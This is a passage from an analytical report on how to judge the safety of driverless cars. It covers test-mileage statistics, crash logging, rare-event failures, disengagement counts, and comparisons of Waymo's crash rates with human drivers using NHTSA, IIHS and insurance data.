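An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million test miles. Under the same formula, an assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs 273 million, almost the same as the classical result.

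The reduction in test miles is real only if the 90 percent starting confidence is justified, because the driving raises the assessor's confidence by just 5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. That would be good evidence that the car can stop on command but, as the Tempe crash showed, weaker evidence that it will detect when it needs to stop.

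A death also greatly increases the number of miles required. With the same 90 percent starting confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, using Zhao and colleagues' formula and their assumption that no car can do better than one death per million billion miles. The increase is so large because, in the least favourable case, the good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. A company that claims its cars are almost perfect can therefore get approval quickly if no one dies, but needs much more evidence after a death.

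Software updates add further doubt. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, even an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse would need about 19 million more clean miles.

### What a coarse log can hide

The calculations also depend on what the fleet records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car carry out its plan or to intervene. The monitor can make an error by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records that the monitor made an error but not which kind.

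Until an error occurs, it makes no difference whether the log records the kind of error. After a single error, an assessor whose log doesn't record the kind can regain the lost confidence after enough further decisions without an error. If the log does record it, the worst-case calculation can require about 1,000 times as many decisions, and under weaker starting assumptions no number is enough.

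A more detailed log can make the monitor harder to approve. An assessor may be confident that errors are rare overall without knowing how they divide between missed dangers and false alarms. A good monitor may therefore be one that almost never misses a danger and whose few errors are all false alarms. If the log then shows a missed danger, that is strong evidence that the monitor is not of this kind. A log that records only "error" can't provide this evidence, so a calculation based on it may look cautious but be too optimistic.

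Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of errors and using the worst result. Their most extreme figures come from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and they count a monitor's decisions without converting them into miles or deaths. Still, their work gives a good reason to record the kind of error, so that a fleet that missed one pedestrian doesn't have the same record as a fleet that made one needless stop.

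### Using crashes and near misses instead of deaths

Injuries and crashes happen often enough that testers could measure them instead of waiting for deaths. In 2013, American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 65 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 percent improvement in the crash rate. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover that distance in about 16 weeks.

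These measurements are useful because injuries and crashes matter in themselves. They can also be used to estimate deaths if the ratio of injuries or crashes to deaths is the same for driverless and human-driven cars. Human drivers had about 71 reported injuries for every death. If a driverless fleet had the same ratio and 80 percent fewer injuries, it would also have 80 percent fewer deaths.

But suppose the fleet avoided most minor collisions and still had rare failures at high speed. If it caused 80 percent fewer injuries but one death for every 14 of them, it would kill as many people per mile as human drivers do. The ratio of deaths to injuries could also be lower for the fleet than for human drivers. Alcohol, which does not impair software, was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, according to figures Kalra and Paddock cite. The only direct way to check the ratio is to count deaths,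 which brings back the original problem. Counting serious injuries separately helps, because they are more common than deaths and closer to them in severity than minor injuries are.

Minor crashes are the weakest substitute, partly because people often don't report them. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, including unreported ones, which is twice the reported figure. A company that reports every minor crash could look worse than human drivers who report only half of theirs.

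If a harm cannot happen without a more frequent event first, the rate of that event puts an upper limit on the rate of the harm, even when the ratio between them is unknown. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss an example from ISO 21448, a car industry standard for dangers that can arise when nothing has broken. An automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. The carmaker has to show that this false braking happens no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Every collision of this kind needs a false braking first, so there can't be more such collisions than false brakings. This limit doesn't cover other dangers, such as the brake failing to work when a pedestrian steps out.

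Betschinske and colleagues reviewed other ways of reducing test mileage and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Each had a substantial weakness or a missing step in its reasoning.

Near misses are more common than crashes but harder to count. Someone has to decide how close counts as a near miss, and the car's own software often supplies the measurements. If the software does not detect a pedestrian, it will not record a near miss with her. Counts of takeovers by safety drivers have a similar problem, because they depend on how cautious the drivers are and what they notice. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling rate of takeovers is not a sound basis for a safety claim.

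Near misses can stand in for deaths when an independent observer records them and they have the same causes as fatal crashes. A camera on a school bus, for example, can record a driverless car passing while children board, even if the car's software did not recognise the bus. Uber's earlier crashes did not share the causes of its fatal crash in Tempe. Its cars had hit a bent bollard and a parked car, and even a very precise rate for such collisions would not have revealed that the software discarded a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her.

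## Why past miles may not predict future safety

The mileage formulas treat every mile as equally risky. In a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's report, one safety engineer read off a graph that a million miles could show a driverless car's crash rate to be no higher than a human's. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the car would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

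A company that uses its record to predict future safety must assume that the software driving the next million miles will behave like the software that drove the last million, and that it will meet the same mix of roads, weather and people. Companies deliberately break both assumptions by updating their software during testing and expanding to new cities when the results look good.

### Software that changes during the test

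According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, so each new version needs some road testing of its own.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) criticises "fly-fix-fly", aviation engineers' term for operating a system, repairing whatever goes wrong and carrying on. Any update, including a repair, can introduce a new fault. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Road testing alone can rule out new faults only if the mileage count restarts at zero after every change. If testers also stop counting a failure once its cause has been repaired, no number of failures can count against the system.

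Outsiders often can't tell which version of a self-driving system drove which miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studied Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 to work out how insurers might price the risk. The reports gave only two version labels for Waymo's fifth-generation system, although Waymo changed how its cars behaved around school buses twice in that period, in August and November 2025.

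### Ten kinds of failure or 100,000

Repairs may barely improve safety, even if every repair works and adds no new fault. Suppose two systems each fail once per 100,000 miles, and engineers repair every kind of failure they see in 10 million miles of testing.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind happens | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
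| Failures in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen and repaired | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the risk removed | Nearly all | About 0.1% |
| Average miles between failures after repair | Very many | About 100,100 |

The two systems had the same failure rate in testing, but System B is almost as dangerous after the repairs as before. To halve its failure rate, engineers would have to see and repair half of its 100,000 kinds of failure, which would take about 6.9 billion miles of driving. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about 33 years to cover that distance.

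System B has a heavy tail, which means that much of its risk comes from a large number of very rare kinds of event. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman gave a similar example in which testers drive a billion miles and meet a dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, the testers see only 1 percent of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by test driving and fixing the failures that occur.

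A company can get a good idea of which system it has by checking whether its failures repeat. Among 100 failures, each kind appears about ten times in System A, while in System B there is only about a 5 percent chance that any kind appears more than once. The share of recent failures that were of a kind engineers had seen before would therefore be worth publishing next to the failure rate.

The example assumes that each repair fixes one kind of failure, but a single fault can cause many. Uber's software discarded an object's path whenever it reclassified the object, which could have led it to misjudge cyclists, wheelchair users and people pushing prams as well as Elaine Herzberg. Repairing such a fault removes a large part of the tail at once.

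Retraining a neural network after a failure might also fix many related failures, or it might not fix even that one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a news report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove, but calls this speculation.

There is also some evidence against concentrating on rare events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90 percent of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skills as well as extreme cases.

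Most crashes seem to happen in ordinary driving, but most driving is ordinary. If 99 percent of miles were ordinary and 90 percent of crashes happened in them, an unusual mile would be 11 times as risky as an ordinary one. A scene that looks ordinary to a person can also be unfamiliar to the software. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction work.

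Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. This definition is a useful reminder not to dismiss a crash as a freak event. But because it counts every mistake a car makes without broken equipment as an edge case, it can't show how heavy the tail of rare events is.

Rare events can also affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give a blizzard, a clock change and Halloween costumes as examples. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week could cover more than 200 million miles between one Halloween and the next without meeting a street full of children in costume. If the software handled costumes badly, many cars could fail on the same evening, before anyone could fix the cause of the first failure.

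### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to test. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous situations are so rare, and involve so many variables, that most driving data contains almost no information about them. They see this, rather than the shape of the distribution's tail, as the essential problem.

A neural network learns from batches of examples. For each batch, the training program averages over the examples to work out how to adjust the network's internal values. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation, a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one, so almost every adjustment is based only on ordinary driving.

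Liu and Feng measure the effect by the variance of the adjustment, which is how much it scatters at random from batch to batch. If a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the examples are dangerous, calculating the adjustment from all the examples instead of only the dangerous ones makes its variance at least 10ʳ times as large. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large.

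The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and only add noise. In practice a network learns a lot from them, including what pedestrians look like, so the real penalty may be much smaller. Still, Liu and Feng report that common examples in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The imbalance also gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous examples to learn from.

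Koopman's argument and the curse of rarity can both be right, because the first is about repairing failures and the second is about learning from them. Each repair achieves less when there are many kinds of failure. But rare failures are hard to learn from however few kinds there are, so a system with just ten kinds would still be hard to train if each happened once in a billion miles.

One remedy is to collect or simulate more rare events. Tesla has proposed finding them by comparing its software's choices with those of human drivers. Liu and Feng also hope for networks that generalise better, since people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. A third approach is to keep the car out of dangerous situations. This has an advantage over the other two because a car that slows down beside parked vehicles is better prepared for whatever comes out from between them,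 even something its training data never included.

### New cities, higher speeds and other people

Moving cars to a new operational design domain can change the risk even if their software stays the same. By Jang's estimate, Waymo's cars had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. If the differences are real, the Phoenix crash rate alone would have been a poor predictor of the rate in San Francisco.

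The true differences between cities may be smaller. Jang estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This probably underestimates recent mileage in Austin, where the service is newer, and overestimates it in Phoenix, where the service is older.

Jang also tried to forecast crash rates in cities without a record, giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic. For Boston, the 95 percent range runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, about a 58-fold difference. The middle forecast, 1.2, is a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, the most similar city in the model. Such a low forecast is hard to believe, and apparently results from leaving out an adjustment for the software version that most of the fleet was using. In tests on the four known cities, weighting by similarity did not clearly improve the predictions.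 Jang calculates that it would take data from about twelve cities to tell whether it helps.

At higher speeds, a car must also recognise hazards from further away. With firm braking and a half-second delay, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 75 metres from 65 mph. A million miles without a crash on city streets are therefore weak evidence that the car will recognise a stationary object on a motorway in time.

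Other road users may also change their behaviour as driverless cars become common. Pedestrians who learn that these cars usually stop may step out with less room to spare, and drivers may cut in front of them more often. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus and the car behind it followed. One case doesn't show how common this is, and the record of a fleet of a few hundred cars can't show what habits people would form around a few hundred thousand.

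### Counting takeovers

Safety drivers prevent some crashes that a driverless car would have. For years, companies and researchers tried to learn from these interventions by counting disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the software detects a problem and hands control to the safety driver, or when the driver decides to take over.

Disengagements are attractive to count because they are far more common than serious crashes, and companies testing on public roads have had to report them. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, during which the company kept updating its software. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasts from such models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

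Some disengagements have little to do with danger, since a driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or an unfamiliar traffic pattern makes them nervous. Disengagement counts also leave out dangerous moments that neither the driver nor the software recognised and that ended well by luck. If people judge a company by its disengagement rate, the company has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

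Disengagements can fall while the danger grows. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the safety driver catches 90 of them. Engineers then halve the mistakes to 50, but the driver has learned to trust the car and catches only 35. Disengagements have fallen from 90 to 35, while uncaught mistakes have risen from 10 to 15. These numbers are invented, but automation complacency, the loss of attention that investigators found in the Tempe crash, could produce this pattern.

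Extrapolating the trend adds another weakness, because a general improvement over several years doesn't mean that every update made the car safer. The forecast for the newest version comes mostly from data on older ones, so if the latest update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until new failures occurred.

A driverless fleet has no safety driver, so it can't use this count. It could count requests for remote assistance instead, but Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. When the software is wrongly confident, the car won't request assistance, and the count will miss the problem.

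### How much an old mile is worth

Restarting the count at zero after every update seems excessive. Successive versions usually share most of their code and behaviour. A company that corrects how its cars pull over, for example, still knows how to make them stop at red lights, so the miles driven before the update should keep some value as evidence.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much by extending their example of an assessor. In that example, the assessor starts with strong confidence in a car and approves it after 69 million miles without a death. The assessor now wants the same 95 percent confidence in a new version. The right-hand column shows their results, and the middle column shows what their formula gives without any miles from the old version.

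| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without the old record | New miles needed with the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | About 170 million |

The old record saves 60 million miles of testing at 99 percent confidence that the update did no harm, but only about 20 million at 80 percent confidence. The value of the old miles therefore depends mostly on how good the reasons for that confidence are.

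In the bottom row, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles the old version needed to pass the same test. This is because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design but has only a comparison for the new one. If the same evidence applies directly to the new version, for example because engineers have verified that its emergency stopping system is unchanged, the assessor can assess it from scratch and require 69 million miles.

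Adding still more old miles can eventually increase the number of new miles needed. With 80 percent confidence and 10 billion clean old miles, the formula requires about 258 million new ones. A record that good suggests the old version was almost perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. This happens because the calculation always uses the least favourable case. No fleet is near such a record, but the result shows that old mileage can't make up for doubt about an update.

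The same formula applies when the car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a similar case in which the software stays fixed and the season changes. It counts driving scenarios instead of miles. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of the total in winter and 9 percent in summer, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous.

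In an illustrative example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor who has seen 200 summer scenarios without a failure can be 84.4 percent confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer driving is easier than winter driving. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

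Moving from summer to winter would be harder to justify, because the known hazards become more common. A comparison of known hazards can also leave out important hazards. Weather records can show that a new city has less rain, but not whether the software can handle its school buses, road signs or festivals. If the hazards have a heavy tail, much of the car's risk may come from rare ones that nobody thought to compare.

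Companies can limit the harm from this uncertainty by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with limited driving and allows more as evidence of safe operation builds up. If a company gives an update to 5 percent of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the updated cars will drive 200,000 miles in the first week. A fault that causes a failure every 20,000 miles would show up about ten times. But if the update made the cars twice as deadly as human drivers, the chance that a death would reveal this in the first week would be less than 1 percent.

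## Crash records of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each. By mid-2026, Waymo had driven enough miles for a useful comparison of injuries. Most of the dispute is about whether the two sets of figures cover the same kinds of crashes on the same kinds of roads.

### What companies must report

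Crash counts for American driverless fleets come mainly from the Standing General Order (SGO), under which NHTSA has collected reports since 2021. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators that the agency has named and served with it. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the automated driving system (ADS) was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The 30-second rule means a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact.

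The company must report a crash within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. These include crashes with more than about $1,000 of damage, and crashes with less damage in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

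Earlier versions of the order covered almost any physical contact, so a fleet's report counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators objected that a car could now fail to detect an approaching vehicle and get hit, and the crash would never appear in the data if the damage was small. NHTSA replied to such comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that minor collisions rarely give it anything to act on. It kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a formal rule.

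NHTSA publishes most of what companies send, but companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and the written account of the crash. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects. Its crash-reporting order doesn't require mileage, so anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the miles from the company.

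### Building a human benchmark

Driverless fleets are compared with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers, which usually starts from police records. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes, and an even larger share of crashes that only damage property, are never reported to the police. Robotaxi companies report much smaller collisions. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported human crashes would therefore make its cars look less safe than they are.

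Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, which are recorded more reliably for both driverless cars and human drivers. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. To allow for unreported injury crashes, it divides the police-reported rate by about 0.68, which raises the rate by 47 percent. It doesn't adjust the rate for airbag crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported, or the rate for serious-injury crashes, because the correction would be uncertain. Leaving these rates unadjusted probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

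Crash rates also depend on where cars drive. Suppose a city's drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would have with that mix of streets. If the fleet's own rate were 2.8, it would match the city average but be 46 percent below the rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets. Waymo divides its service areas into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

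The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the human figure of one per 200 would make it look twice as dangerous. The mistake is easy to make with national statistics, which for 2022 give 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

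### Waymo's figures

The table shows Waymo's crash results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | −82% |
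| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The previous release, described by Waymo (2026), covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March and gave reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent for the first three rows. These reductions barely changed with the 50 million miles added since. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in that previous release that consistent results across cities helped support the conclusions.

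Waymo's researchers have also published earlier versions of the comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In 2024, they reported that over 7.1 million miles the company's cars had an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers and a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes. In 2025, they extended the study to 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Peer reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but they don't audit the company's mileage.

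### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of each automated-vehicle crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

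The study began with 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded about a quarter, mostly because the crash happened off the public road, a person was driving, or the incident was not really a crash. Of the remaining 736, it classified 159 as crashes that people would or might have reported. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

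The result relies on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable, which they checked against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of the rest. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes alone, the police were involved in about 83 of them. Using that number instead of 64 would put Waymo's rate about 59 percent below the human one, so the finding doesn't depend heavily on how the researchers classified the crashes.

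Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in little more than half a million miles.

### Why San Francisco matters so much

On its own page, Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. This is higher than the 35 percent partly because Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries. For injuries alone, their San Francisco figures show a 76 percent reduction. Most of the remaining difference comes from the human benchmark.

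The table gives injury rates per million miles. Its last column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the human rates from the IIHS study.

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
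| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

After the correction, the two benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. This is most likely because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive, many of them in the dense city. Waymo's choice probably gives the fairer comparison. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the roughly 1,020 injury crashes that human drivers would be expected to have, so using the lower rate there cuts the expected total to about 625 and Waymo's overall reduction from 82 to about 71 percent.

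The table also shows that the rate for Waymo's cars varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. A larger percentage reduction in one city than in another may therefore reflect differences in the local human drivers, or in how well their crashes were measured, more than differences in the robotaxis.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated, or to other companies. The president of their institute similarly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

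### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of crash reports. Crash counts include every crash in which another driver hit a robotaxi waiting at a light. A liability claim usually means someone thinks the robotaxi's side should pay, so claims give some indication of who was responsible.

Waymo reported that over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. In a later study of about 25 million miles, the reductions were 88 percent for property-damage claims and 92 percent for injury claims. Part of the difference might have come from the cars being new, with good brakes and modern safety equipment, so Swiss Re and Waymo also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, respectively.

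These studies share several authors with Waymo's own papers, so they are not fully independent. They are still useful because they would go wrong for different reasons. An error in the correction for unreported crashes would not affect a count of insurance claims, and a claimant's decision to sue would not affect the IIHS count. In all three approaches, Waymo has a much better safety record than human drivers.

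### Serious injuries and deaths

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, compared with the 58 expected with human drivers. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, but chance alone is a very poor explanation for the whole gap.

Missing cases are a greater worry. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records a disabling injury or a death, and it marks the outcome as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If five of the unknown cases were serious crashes, the count would rise to 8 and the reduction would fall to 86 percent. The reduction would still be large, but Waymo should state the number of unknown cases next to the headline figure because they could change it.

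Death rates are harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on any company's automated cars through 2024. Human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars covered, so Waymo's lack of any is unremarkable. For the longer period to June 2026, Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has not yet driven enough to detect a difference in them. Because of this grouping, the comparison can include at most three fatal crashes, apart from any among the unknown cases.

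At the national death rate, about 3 people would die over this distance. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison because they give the rate at which vehicles were in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. At that rate, human drivers would be in about 6 fatal crashes over the same distance. This number is higher partly because it counts each vehicle involved, and a crash that kills one person can involve several vehicles.

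If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, the record would prove little, because a fleet that had fatal crashes at the human rate would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If none were fatal, the record would be much stronger evidence, because such a fleet would have no fatal crashes only about 1 time in 400. Publishing the number of fatal crashes would therefore be useful now, even though the fleet has driven far fewer than the billions of miles needed to measure its death rate precisely.

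### Which kinds of crash the cars avoid

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and in 2 injury crashes involving no other road user, compared with 72 expected. The advantage was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

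*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint from November, compares the share of crashes that each crash type makes up among driverless cars with its share among human drivers. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can include Cruise and other companies that publish little or no mileage. It can't show which group is safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

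Jang compared a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers with the driverless cases among 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024. Jang used a language model to classify each incident by crash type from the company's account. Many of the incidents were too minor for anyone to call the police, so Jang used five definitions of a crash serious enough to compare. Some were based on injuries, airbags and towing, and others on whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash.

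The number of driverless crashes depends on whether the definition includes crashes reported with a remote operator. Waymo enters "None" in the driver-type field, but Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators brings the total to 576.

Two differences appeared under every combination of these choices. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless fleets' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also lower, at 0.16 to 0.56 times the human share.

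The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two. The language model assigned the right crash type only about 74 percent of the time, but its errors made single-vehicle crashes look too common, so the true difference is probably larger. The federal form has no field for whether a car turned across another's path, so Jang couldn't measure the model's accuracy for those crashes. An indirect check, based on how the vehicles were moving before the crash, supported the turning result in most versions of the comparison, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

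### Who hits whom from behind

Every ordinary rear-end crash between two cars has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the ratio of hitting to being hit is 1 among human drivers. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind.

A low ratio doesn't prove good driving, because a car that brakes abruptly for no reason would get hit often, which would also lower its ratio. The IIHS rates help to separate the two explanations. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars, although this difference could just about be chance. The low ratio therefore seems to come from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the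 vehicle ahead, and there is no sign that they get hit unusually often.

A driverless car may contribute to some crashes in which another vehicle hits it from behind. Teoh and colleagues studied 53 front-to-rear crashes of automated vehicles that people would or might have reported to the police. They judged that the automated vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in 7 of them, although it was the striking vehicle in only 3.

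### Tow trucks and empty cars

Jang also found features of the federal data that could mislead users. Researchers often treat a towed vehicle as a sign of a severe crash. In the full set of reports, there were 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, perhaps because a light knock has put a sensor out of alignment. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it.

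Counting any tow as a sign of severity can create a false finding. By that measure, crashes while reversing appear 10 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but no such crashes remain if only a tow of the other vehicle counts. With the same change, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fall from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

Empty cars make crashes of driverless cars look less severe, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, 66 percent of those with human drivers involved an injury, compared with 28 percent of those with driverless cars and 44 percent of those with driverless cars carrying passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

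That doesn't mean they account for 42 percent of Waymo's advantage in injuries per mile, most of which comes from having fewer crashes. Waymo makes the good point that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes. The empty seats are arguably a benefit too, since nobody is in them to get hurt. But empty trips add traffic, and if robotaxis drive more miles than the cars they replace, some of the benefit per mile disappears.

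### Objections to the comparison

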